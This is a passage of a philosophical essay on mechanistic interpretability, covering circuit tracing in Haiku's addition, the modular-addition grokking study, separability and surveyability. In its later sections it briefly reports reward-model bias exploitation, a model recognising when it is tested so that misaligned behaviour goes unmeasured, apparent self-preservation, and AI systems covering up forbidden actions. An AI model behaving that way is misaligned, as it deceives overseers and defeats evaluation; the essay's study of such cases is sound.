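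Khalifa (2017), in a review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, finds de Regt's idea of a theory too loose. De Regt excludes intelligent design because nobody can use it to construct specific explanations that fit the evidence, but he accepts the loosely defined principles of psychology and sociology. Khalifa doubts that these principles do any better. Circuit research seems to meet de Regt's standard, since its principles lead to specific, testable claims about which feature affects which.

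The idea of superposition helps specialists decide what to ignore. A specialist who sees a large weight between two unrelated features suspects interference before looking for a mechanism. If superposition turns out to be the wrong explanation, as some researchers now think, specialists will have to change some of these habits.

Much of a graph's intelligibility comes from the names researchers give its features. Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features that respond to particular words, which are common in early layers, and features that promote particular words as output, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract. To label them, the researchers looked at the texts on which a feature is active, the tokens it promotes, and the other features it connects to. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones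 more reliable.

A label lets readers apply what they already know. Someone who sees a "Michael Jordan" node in a graph about sport will look for a path to basketball. But a label can also mislead readers. The researchers' group of features for Michael Jordan includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", which a reader who knew only the label would have no reason to expect. The researchers included it because it played the right role on this prompt, and they report that even imperfect labels reveal a good deal of structure.

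Grouping features into supernodes is the part of the work that most resembles choosing an idealisation in physics. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They may also group features by the contexts in which they are active, their effects on the output or their connections, depending on what they want to show. Grouping features is therefore a skill in de Regt's sense. More recent work uses language models to label and group features, which suggests that machines can take over at least some of this task.

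**Plots.** A practised reader can recognise a feature almost at once from an operand plot of its activity on all 10,000 sums, which would be unreadable as a table. A feature for a first number ending in 6 appears as ten parallel stripes, and an ideal feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, would appear as 200 dots in a regularly repeating pattern. Within this small domain, the plot completely describes what the feature responds to. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects de Regt's theory with this kind of visualisation, which can compress information and make it easier to reason qualitatively about a model.

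Pruned graphs are still too dense to take in at once, so Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer. Researchers can click on a node to see what the feature responds to, follow a path through the graph, return to earlier nodes, and group features into supernodes. The viewer adds nothing to the graph's content but makes the graph much easier to use, and for de Regt, intelligibility is about ease of use. A similar tool can do little for people who lack the skills to use it, as when beginners struggled to generalise from PatchLens.

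The toolkit also encourages quick, intuitive judgements. According to Höhl, de Regt thinks that scientists can develop reliable intuitions if their environment is sufficiently stable and they can learn its regularities through practice. Circuit researchers can practise a great deal, because they can test a guess by intervening on the network. But their environment is not very stable, since the models and the methods for dividing them into features change every year or so. A researcher's reliable intuitions about Haiku's features may not carry over to the next model.

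### The addition circuit under de Regt's test

In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. A specialist can conclude, without calculating anything, that damaging the last-digit pathway should produce an answer of about the right size but with the wrong last digit.

Ameisen and colleagues found roughly this when they intervened. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole pathway, including the lookup feature for 6 + 9 and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features instead degraded the estimate but not the last-digit pathway. Suppressing the lookup feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the final feature for a sum ending in 95 spread them more widely.

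These are characteristic consequences in de Regt's sense, and someone who knows the toolkit can see most of them in the diagram. So the concepts of circuit tracing seem to pass the test in the case of addition, but the particular numbers the model produced are harder to interpret.

When the researchers suppressed the "6" features, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the "9" features gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would have produced.

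One could say that 98 supports the account and 91 is a small anomaly. This is too generous, because nothing in the graph implies that the model replaces a missing digit with a copy of the other one. The researchers also didn't simply remove the "6" features. They reversed their sign, which pushes later features away from 6 without pointing to any other digit. To see how little the match proves, suppose that suppression made the model choose at random among the nine wrong last digits. The idea that the model doubles the remaining digit would still come out right at least once in two tries about 21% of the time:

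1 − (8/9)² ≈ 0.21

De Regt can fairly reply that 91 doesn't count against the theory's intelligibility, because the test concerns qualitative consequences and the answer was, as expected, about the right size with the wrong last digit. A physicist who says that heating a gas will raise its pressure hasn't failed if the exact pressure comes as a surprise. But the physicist can then use the kinetic theory to calculate the exact pressure from the speeds of the molecules, so the same concepts provide both predictions. The researchers, by contrast, had to run the network to learn that the answer was 91, and nobody has explained the final 1 in terms of features.

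The concepts predict the effects of inserting a feature better than the effects of suppressing one. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with a 9 + 9 feature in the journal citation, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The inserted feature specifies a new last digit, so the prediction is exact and its success is stronger evidence.

The case also illustrates an objection in Khalifa's review. De Regt requires explanations to be intelligible, consistent and adequate to the observations, but Khalifa thinks that just-so stories, invented to fit what we already know, could meet all three requirements. If the researchers had suppressed only the "6" features, the idea that Haiku adds 9 to itself would have been intelligible, consistent and adequate to the only observation. The problem appeared only when they tried a second case. Khalifa's demand that scientists compare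 explanations and Hills's demand that people reason about new cases both offer some protection against such stories.

A stricter version of de Regt's test would have people other than the graph's builders make the predictions. Ameisen and colleagues mark in their diagrams where they expect an intervention to have an effect, but they also chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. One could give the graph to specialists who hadn't seen the results and ask them to predict what each intervention would do. If they did much better than specialists who had only the prompt and the answer, this would be good evidence that the graph makes the network intelligible to them.

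### Where human categories fail

Addition is a favourable case because people already have precise concepts for digits and sums. Other cases can be less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts that Haiku completes with "during", although anyone who knew what the model was about to write would expect a "say during" feature in every graph.

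The human category is partly right, because the twelve computations share a final step in which the model uses the same weights to convert its final activations into a score for "during". But they don't share a feature that corresponds to the category. One possible reason is that the transcoder divides the category more finely than people do, with separate features for "during" in different kinds of sentence. Researchers often find that larger sets of features split broad categories this way. If that happened here, a transcoder of another size might have a single "say during" feature, and the mismatch would be due more to the transcoder than to Haiku.

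Either way, a reader who sees the label "say during" in one graph may expect that suppressing those features would also stop the model from saying "during" on the other prompts. This won't work on prompts where different features produce the word.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Haiku's 6 + 9 feature is active on sums, a table of astronomical observations and a journal citation. No ordinary word covers these cases, although what they have in common is easy to describe once someone has pointed it out.

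### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect such mismatches. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared usually differ on closer inspection. They conclude that people should develop new words (neologisms) for machine concepts we need to learn and human concepts we want to teach to machines.

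Their examples of machine concepts come from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised top players of the board game Go with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues hold that people have yet to understand the general idea behind the move. Researchers later identified concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title. So people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts. But these four were among the strongest players in the world, and Hewitt and colleagues say that a new concept has to be within reach of the person learning it.

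Hewitt and colleagues also expect new words to reduce confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests the network has the human concept of sentiment. They would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, to remind readers that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out. The same precaution would be useful for the "Michael Jordan" feature that responds to "synergy".

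A good word, in their view, is neither too precise nor too general. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. By this standard, a supernode has roughly the right level of detail for one prompt, but researchers assemble it anew each time, so it doesn't yet work like a word that people can reuse.

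Hewitt and colleagues made a first attempt to put the proposal into practice. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained the lists of numbers that represent these words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One new word let them control the length of responses, and another made responses more varied. They also trained a word for the model's own notion of a good response.

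The words for length and variety show that a new word can be a good way to control a model, but not that it improves understanding, since people already knew what length and variety were. The word for "good" is closer to the original aim, but someone still has to read the responses it produces and work out what they have in common. De Regt's test suggests judging a new word by whether people who have learned it can predict what the model will do in cases they haven't seen.

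One objection is that we already have all the words we need, because we can always describe a new concept by combining existing words. The 6 + 9 feature seems to support this. Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions may always be possible, but reply that they slow communication and are hard to combine. Without the word "house", we would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good argument for short names, but a weaker one for the claim in their title, since if we can describe a concept at length, we can understand it with our existing vocabulary.

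They also reject the hope that a complete map of circuits would be enough for understanding. Neuroscientists have mapped the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without understanding the worm satisfactorily, and the components that mechanistic interpretability finds may be hard for people to learn. The worm comparison is a fair objection to anyone who wants only a map, but it is less fair to circuit tracing, where researchers label, prune and group because the full map is unreadable.

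### Whether networks contain explanations

Hewitt and colleagues see concepts as something people and machines have to negotiate. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue instead that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks can generalise. The world has regularities, and so does the data used to train networks. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have picked up some of these regularities, and must therefore have internal structure. Something has structure, in their sense, if it has a description shorter than a full list of observations. A pendulum's motion, for example, follows from an equation and a starting position. Their term "ur-explanation" refers to the ideal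 explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of this learned structure, which consists of the computations the network performs on its internal representations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies closely match the network's own, layer by layer, over a range of inputs. If they are right, Khalifa and Strevens can specify what a correct explanation of a network must capture.

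De Regt would probably object to the idea that a network contains explanations to be extracted, because he holds that explanations are always items of knowledge, which people construct with the help of a theory. On this view, a network contains mechanisms but not explanations of them, just as a gas contains molecules but not the kinetic theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer that they mean "explanation" in the "ontic" sense, in which the mechanism itself is the explanation. That makes their claim more plausible but also weaker. Extracting the mechanism still requires people to choose, label and group units, so de Regt's questions about skill still apply.

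The definition of explanatory faithfulness has a related weakness, because a complete copy of the network would match it perfectly at every layer and explain nothing. The replacement model with its error terms would apparently also count as fully faithful on a single prompt, although it may work by different mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could require faithfulness across a wide range of inputs and exclude error terms from explanations. They also accept that an explanation must be more than a compact description, since a zip file doesn't usually help anyone understand the original document.

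A network may also have more than one explanation to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several circuits and several algorithms could meet the usual standards for the same behaviour. These results don't refute their claim, because better standards might single out one candidate. But researchers can't tell from the usual tests alone whether they have extracted the network's explanation or constructed one of several that fit.

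Even if a unique explanation exists, people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as an open question and propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. Compressibility doesn't establish the principle, since a short description may use concepts that no person has. Ayonrinde has since proposed teaching machine concepts to people, which brings this view closer to that of Hewitt and colleagues. The conjecture would be hard to refute, because when researchers fail to understand an algorithm, someone can always say they haven't yet found the right concepts.

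## Explaining one behaviour and understanding the whole network

Most circuit studies explain one thing that a network does, such as adding two numbers or picking out a name. Someone deciding whether to trust a network with new kinds of work would like to know more. Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding from objectual understanding. Explanatory understanding is understanding why one particular thing is so, such as why the 8:15 train was late this morning. Objectual understanding is understanding a whole subject or system, such as the railway, including how its parts relate to each other.

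The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig drew attention to objectual understanding in a 2003 book. On his account, a person who understands a subject grasps how the pieces of a large body of information about it explain and support one another, rather than only knowing each piece separately. Christoph Kelp later proposed that this understanding comes in degrees, and that people understand a subject better the more comprehensive and well connected their knowledge of it is. Khalifa argues that whatever matters in objectual understanding is just understanding many explanations and how they relate.

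The dispute matters less for circuit research than one might expect, because Kvanvig and Khalifa agree that unconnected explanations do not amount to understanding. Both would therefore want to know how one circuit is related to another.

### The additive argument

One can state the hope that circuits add up as an argument:

1. A good circuit gives explanatory understanding of one behaviour.
2. Everything a network does consists of such behaviours.
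3. The behaviours are separable, meaning that the explanation of each one stays correct and complete when we add the others.
4. Therefore, with enough circuits, we would understand the whole network.

Separability is the weak premise, because what one component does can depend on others. In GPT-2 small, for instance, what a backup name mover head does depends on whether the main name mover heads are working. An explanation that left out the backup heads would work well for ordinary sentences but fail when something interfered with the main heads.

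Khalifa's view suggests repairing the argument by adding explanations of how the mechanisms interact, but this makes the task much larger. A thousand mechanisms form 499,500 pairs, and although most pairs probably don't interact in any way that matters, researchers still have to find out which ones do.

Some facts about a network also concern all its behaviours at once. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, this answer came mostly from features for recipes in general, and only weakly from features that represent the biases of reward models.

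Someone who had read this graph would understand the answer about soup fairly well. But the bias features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject. This is probably the most important fact about that model, and a reader could not learn it from the graph for one answer. The researchers found it by studying features and graphs, so explanations of single answers can lead to knowledge of the whole network, but only with further work.

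### The network that adds on a dial

The best example of understanding a whole network involves a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network was trained on 30% of them.

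*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this network places numbers on a circle, where going past the end leads back to the start. It then adds two numbers by adding their angles. A network could in principle also add by lining the numbers up along a direction and sliding one against the other.

The network does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On circle k, the number n has the angle w × n, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of its angles and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

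cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of one term from each circle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

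The circle for frequency 14 can be pictured as a dial with 113 marks, on which each number lies 14 marks past the one before. To add 70 and 60, we first find each number on the dial. The number 70 is 980 marks from the start, which is eight full turns and 76 marks. The number 60 is 840 marks from the start, or seven turns and 49 marks. Adding 76 and 49 gives 125, which is one turn and 12 marks. The number 17 is 238 marks from the start, or two turns and 12 marks, so it lies at the same mark as the sum.

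In degrees, the angles for 70 and 60 are about 242.1 and 156.1, and the angle for the sum is 38.2. The first identity gives the same result:

(−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) ≈ 0.786 ≈ cos(38.2°)

One dial would be unreliable, because the wrong answer 9 lies at mark 13, next to the correct answer 17, and scores 0.998. But on the dial for frequency 35, 9 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. If all five dials counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 9 about 1.4.

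Nanda and colleagues broke the network's weights down into frequencies and found that almost all of the 56 possible frequencies were missing. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the map from neurons to scores. The formula above, with one adjustable weight per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million scores.

The researchers also intervened on the network by removing parts of its computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made it perform much worse. When they removed everything except those five from the scores, its error fell by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made it perform worse than random guessing.

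This comes close to objectual understanding. The account covers every possible input, describes how the parts work together, and explains why the answers are right. It also explains part of how the network learned. The network memorised its training examples early on, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested the network with only the five frequencies, and then without them, and found that the circular method had been forming since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the study to show that interpretability can reveal how a network learns as well as how it computes.

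The description did not fit 79 of the 512 neurons well. The network also performed better when the researchers removed what the algorithm didn't cover, so the algorithm describes a slightly cleaner network than the one they trained.

The study also gives little support to the additive argument. Nanda and colleagues found one structure that covers all the sums, rather than explaining 70 + 60, then another sum, and so on until they understood the network. It helped that the network is largely separable, since most neurons work with a single frequency and the results for the five frequencies add up at the end. Nobody has shown that a large language model is separable in this way.

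### What happened to the account

The study is now nearly four years old, and researchers have since disputed some of its details. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, reported that similar transformers can learn a different algorithm. They called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that, according to Zhong and colleagues, a single network can run several such algorithms in parallel.

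In the Pizza, the network treats the two numbers as arrows from the centre of the circle and adds the arrows rather than their angles. The resulting arrow points halfway between the two and gets shorter the further apart they are, vanishing when they are opposite. The strength of the signal therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers, not their sum. Zhong and colleagues linked the Clock to networks with learned attention and the Pizza to networks with uniform attention.

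Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. The supposed Clock network had the same flat, disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

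Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues build on work that found a universal algorithm for modular addition. According to that work, neurons in the first layer add one wave for each number, whereas Nanda and colleagues had said that they also multiply waves. Both accounts include the circles and the small set of frequencies, but they disagree about this intermediate step. If the newer account is right, someone who relied on the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues could have predicted the network's answers perfectly while being wrong about how its neurons produce them.

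Researchers are still studying the small case in 2026. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with enough neurons of the simpler kind almost certainly gives the right answer. Each neuron adds a wave for a and a wave for b, with random starting points, and outputs zero if the total is negative. The proof is about weights set by hand, so it shows that the method can work but not that trained networks use it.

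*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines how a neural network does multiplication modulo 113. Earlier studies had found that networks seemed to need all frequencies for multiplication, which suggested a messier and less interpretable algorithm. That impression came from using a method of analysis suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When the researchers analysed their network in terms of exponents, only a few frequencies mattered and the neurons fell into clear groups. A network that seems to have no interpretable parts may therefore have them in a form that nobody has looked for yet.

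### How much of a large model circuit tracing covers

Modular addition became so clear because the explanation covered every input, which can't be done for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens. At best, a moderate number of mechanisms might account for most prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this figure doesn't measure how much of Haiku they understood. Even in the successful cases, they say, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They estimated the figure informally from prompts they chose themselves, and counted a prompt as a success if they learned something interesting about it.

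Their work is also relevant to separability. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. But the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to work out the answer and use a shortcut at the same time.

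Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms like these on almost every prompt. Some are modular, meaning that they handle different aspects of the task fairly independently. Their clearest example is the separate pathways for addition, whose connections researchers could follow across all 10,000 sums. But they say that mechanisms are modular only "sometimes", and the additive argument works only if they normally are.

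Labour is also a constraint, though perhaps not the main one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that when the method works, a trained person can usually form an overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. At two hours each, a million graphs would take one person about a thousand working years. Automation could greatly reduce that time, but it wouldn't help much with the prompts that gave no satisfying insight, and it wouldn't show how the mechanisms interact.

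### A microprocessor as a test

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the usual methods of their field would work on a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, and used the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its "behaviours".

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording imitated the study of brain damage by disabling each transistor in turn and checking which games still ran. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, so it would be wrong to infer, as a neuroscientist might, that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and for patterns across the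 whole chip. They found plenty of structure in the data but nothing close to an engineer's description of the processor.

The experiment is a warning for circuit researchers, who use much the same method when they disable an attention head and measure the damage. They have some protection against being misled. Some, such as Wang and colleagues, also examine what each head does, and researchers who trace circuits can follow the connections between parts, which Jonas and Kording's simplest experiments ignored.

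The study does more damage to the additive argument. A processor is organised around fetching instructions, storing numbers and doing arithmetic, and every game uses all of these. Someone could explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and a hundred other games without realising that it runs whatever program it receives. Explaining a network one behaviour at a time carries the same risk, since the behaviours that interest people may not match the way the network is organised.

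In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Kording drew the more radical conclusion that we may understand a trained neural network best through its architecture and the way it learns. The code that defines and trains an image classifier can fit in fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network has millions of weights. They suggested that neuroscientists might similarly do better to study how brains develop and learn than to catalogue what each neuron responds to.

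This is an attractive idea, partly because a person can grasp 100 lines of code. Grasping them gives a kind of objectual understanding, but of a type of network rather than a particular one. The same code trained on different data produces networks that do quite different things, and nobody could have worked out from the training code alone that the model with the chocolate bias would keep its bias features active in every conversation. The study of modular addition suggests that the two approaches work best together. Nanda and colleagues needed facts about training to explain why the network eventually dropped what it had memorised, and they needed to know the network's algorithm to detect that anything was changing before then.

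### Whether networks come apart into mechanisms

Philosophers who write about circuits disagree about whether the parts that circuit explanations describe really exist in the network. In philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, says what each one does, and shows how they interact.

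In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook say they think that mechanistic explanations can reveal a network's functional organisation. Marcin Rabiza takes a similar view and describes a strategy in which researchers divide the network into components, work out what each one does, and then put them back together to see whether they account for the behaviour. Rabiza uses examples from image recognition and language models, and argues that this strategy can reveal elements that simpler methods of explanation miss.

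Stein presents a dilemma in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* (2026). Several philosophers have argued that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition and so can't be understood through mechanistic explanations. Neural networks seem to have that kind of structure, so either they are less complex than they appear or mechanistic interpretability doesn't provide mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that the empirical evidence counts against the first option, and that central examples from the field aren't mechanistic explanations.

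The indirect-object circuit gives Stein some support. Rabiza's last step is to check whether the parts, put back together, behave like the whole. On ordinary sentences they nearly do. But the most damaging removals that Wang and colleagues found made the circuit behave very differently from the full model, and the MLPs remained unexplained. Kästner and Crook could reply that biologists also publish incomplete mechanisms and fill them in over decades. That is a fair defence of the circuit as a first sketch, but it doesn't show that a complete version exists.

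The small networks are evidence against Stein's view as a general claim. Researchers can decompose the network for modular addition, largely by frequency, and they could decompose the one for multiplication once they found the right way to look at it. Each network has a single task with a simple mathematical structure, so they show that decomposition is possible for some networks but provide little evidence about Haiku. On present evidence, decomposability seems to vary between networks and between behaviours. For instance, Haiku's addition has fairly distinct parts, but much of its other behaviour may not.

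In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true decomposition, as both sides may be assuming. Researchers often worry that a larger set of features splits broad features into narrower ones, leaving it unclear which set is correct. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Mechanisms contain further mechanisms, and the best way to divide a system depends on whether one wants to control it, predict it or detect when it is deceiving someone.

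This pluralism makes individual circuits easier to defend, since a circuit can be useful without being the only correct way to divide the network. But it makes objectual understanding harder, because if several good decompositions cut across one another, a person who wants to understand the whole network has to grasp both what each contains and how they fit together.

### What laboratories now try to do

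Two of the laboratories that invested most in reverse-engineering networks have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier worked out the algorithm for modular addition, was one of the eight.

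They give several reasons. Progress towards full understanding had disappointed them, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Methods for finding features leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, as the backup heads do, which makes it hard to learn what the disabled part was for. And modern models act over long sequences of steps and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single next word.

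The team now prefers to choose a practical problem and measure progress on it. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had solved a real problem while understanding very little of the network, and much more elaborate methods for finding features did no better.

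The example is a good argument that people can use interpretability without objectual understanding. It doesn't show that objectual understanding is impossible or worthless, and the DeepMind team claims neither. They call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and say it might still succeed with more time and investment.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind got mostly negative results when it tried to apply sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, to practical tasks. Its interpretability researchers now work on probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and on what they call model forensics. In one case, a model had seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced its behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

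Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In the team's update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says this is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Barez and colleagues still list the ambitious search for complete understanding among the field's six current orientations, alongside the pragmatic one.

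Much of the new work aims at explanatory understanding. In a forensic investigation, researchers try to explain why a model did one particular thing, and they can succeed even if they don't understand most of the network. But laboratories are still pursuing broader descriptions too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version of a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The tool uses one fixed map per layer for all prompts, so researchers can apply it widely. It can show that a model represents Texas, but researchers still need a circuit to explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

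## Surveyability of circuits with hundreds of components

Even the explanation of a single answer can be too long for anyone to take in. An argument or explanation is surveyable if a person can go through it and take it in as a whole. Philosophers of mathematics have argued about surveyability for nearly fifty years, mostly because of one proof that nobody can read through.

### The four-colour theorem

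The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) summarises their proof. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Such a map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, but any map that contains one of these arrangements can't be the smallest, which is a contradiction. The list has more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to work through by hand in a lifetime.

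In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof is. Traditionally, mathematicians find a proof convincing, can survey it, and can write it out in a formal language. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and can be formalised, but nobody can survey it. Our confidence in it depends partly on evidence that computers work properly. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem partly through a kind of experiment.

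Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko uses "survey" in several senses, including taking in a proof at a glance and checking every step. Tymoczko also admits that a complete printout of the computer's work would be of little use to mathematicians, although it would show them every step. In *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, Bassler (2006) calls a proof locally surveyable if a person can check each of its steps, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem.

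An argument can have local or global surveyability without the other. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof locally, but its overall plan fits in a paragraph. Conversely, a student can check every line of a long calculation without understanding its overall plan.

Tymoczko's critics mostly discussed how proofs are checked. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. He argued that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a reader can't follow it, and that the same is true of a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought calculation has always had an empirical side, whether people or machines do it, so the case was nothing new. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we don't know the theorem by reasoning alone, but held that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel recalled that at an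 early talk, listeners over 40 couldn't believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations.

Teller's reply is convincing about proofs but applies poorly to circuit explanations. A proof can establish a theorem even if no single person can follow it. The main purpose of an explanation is to make someone understand, so an explanation that nobody can follow fails, even if every part of it is true.

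### Access without surveying

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) brought surveyability into the debate about computers. They start from Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity and treat the relevant elements of a process as the steps of a justification for its result. A person may lack access to these steps, for instance because the computer discards them too quickly, or may have access to every step but be unable to check them all. On their definition, a process is opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps". They call a justification surveyable when its length is finite and someone can check it in a finite amount of time, though the limit depends on the person.

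Anyone who has downloaded a neural network's weights has access to every step of its computation. Because of the "and" in the definition, a literal reading would make the network transparent to them, however little they could survey. Durán and Formanek surely mean that a system is opaque to someone who either lacks access to the steps or can't survey them, since they say that even full access usually leaves a person unable to check the steps.

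Their definition also concerns only local surveyability. A person who had checked every multiplication in a network would satisfy it, but might still have no idea why the network gave its answer.

People can have fewer steps to check when they already understand parts of a system. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small electronic circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works may treat it as a single step, and so may be able to justify every step of a very simple machine-code program. Circuit researchers hope to do the same with neural networks by replacing a large amount of arithmetic with a few parts that people already understand.

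### The size of an attribution graph

According to Ameisen and colleagues, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. At ten seconds an edge, a person would need about 56 hours to check 20,000 edges. Researchers usually spend an hour or two on a graph, so they can't be surveying it locally. They follow the strongest paths and ignore most of the rest.

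Pruning further makes a graph easier to survey but leaves more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. Each edge is then a share of the node's input. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The score is the average share of input that the graph accounts for, with influential nodes counting for more:

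completeness = sum of (influence × explained share) ÷ sum of influence

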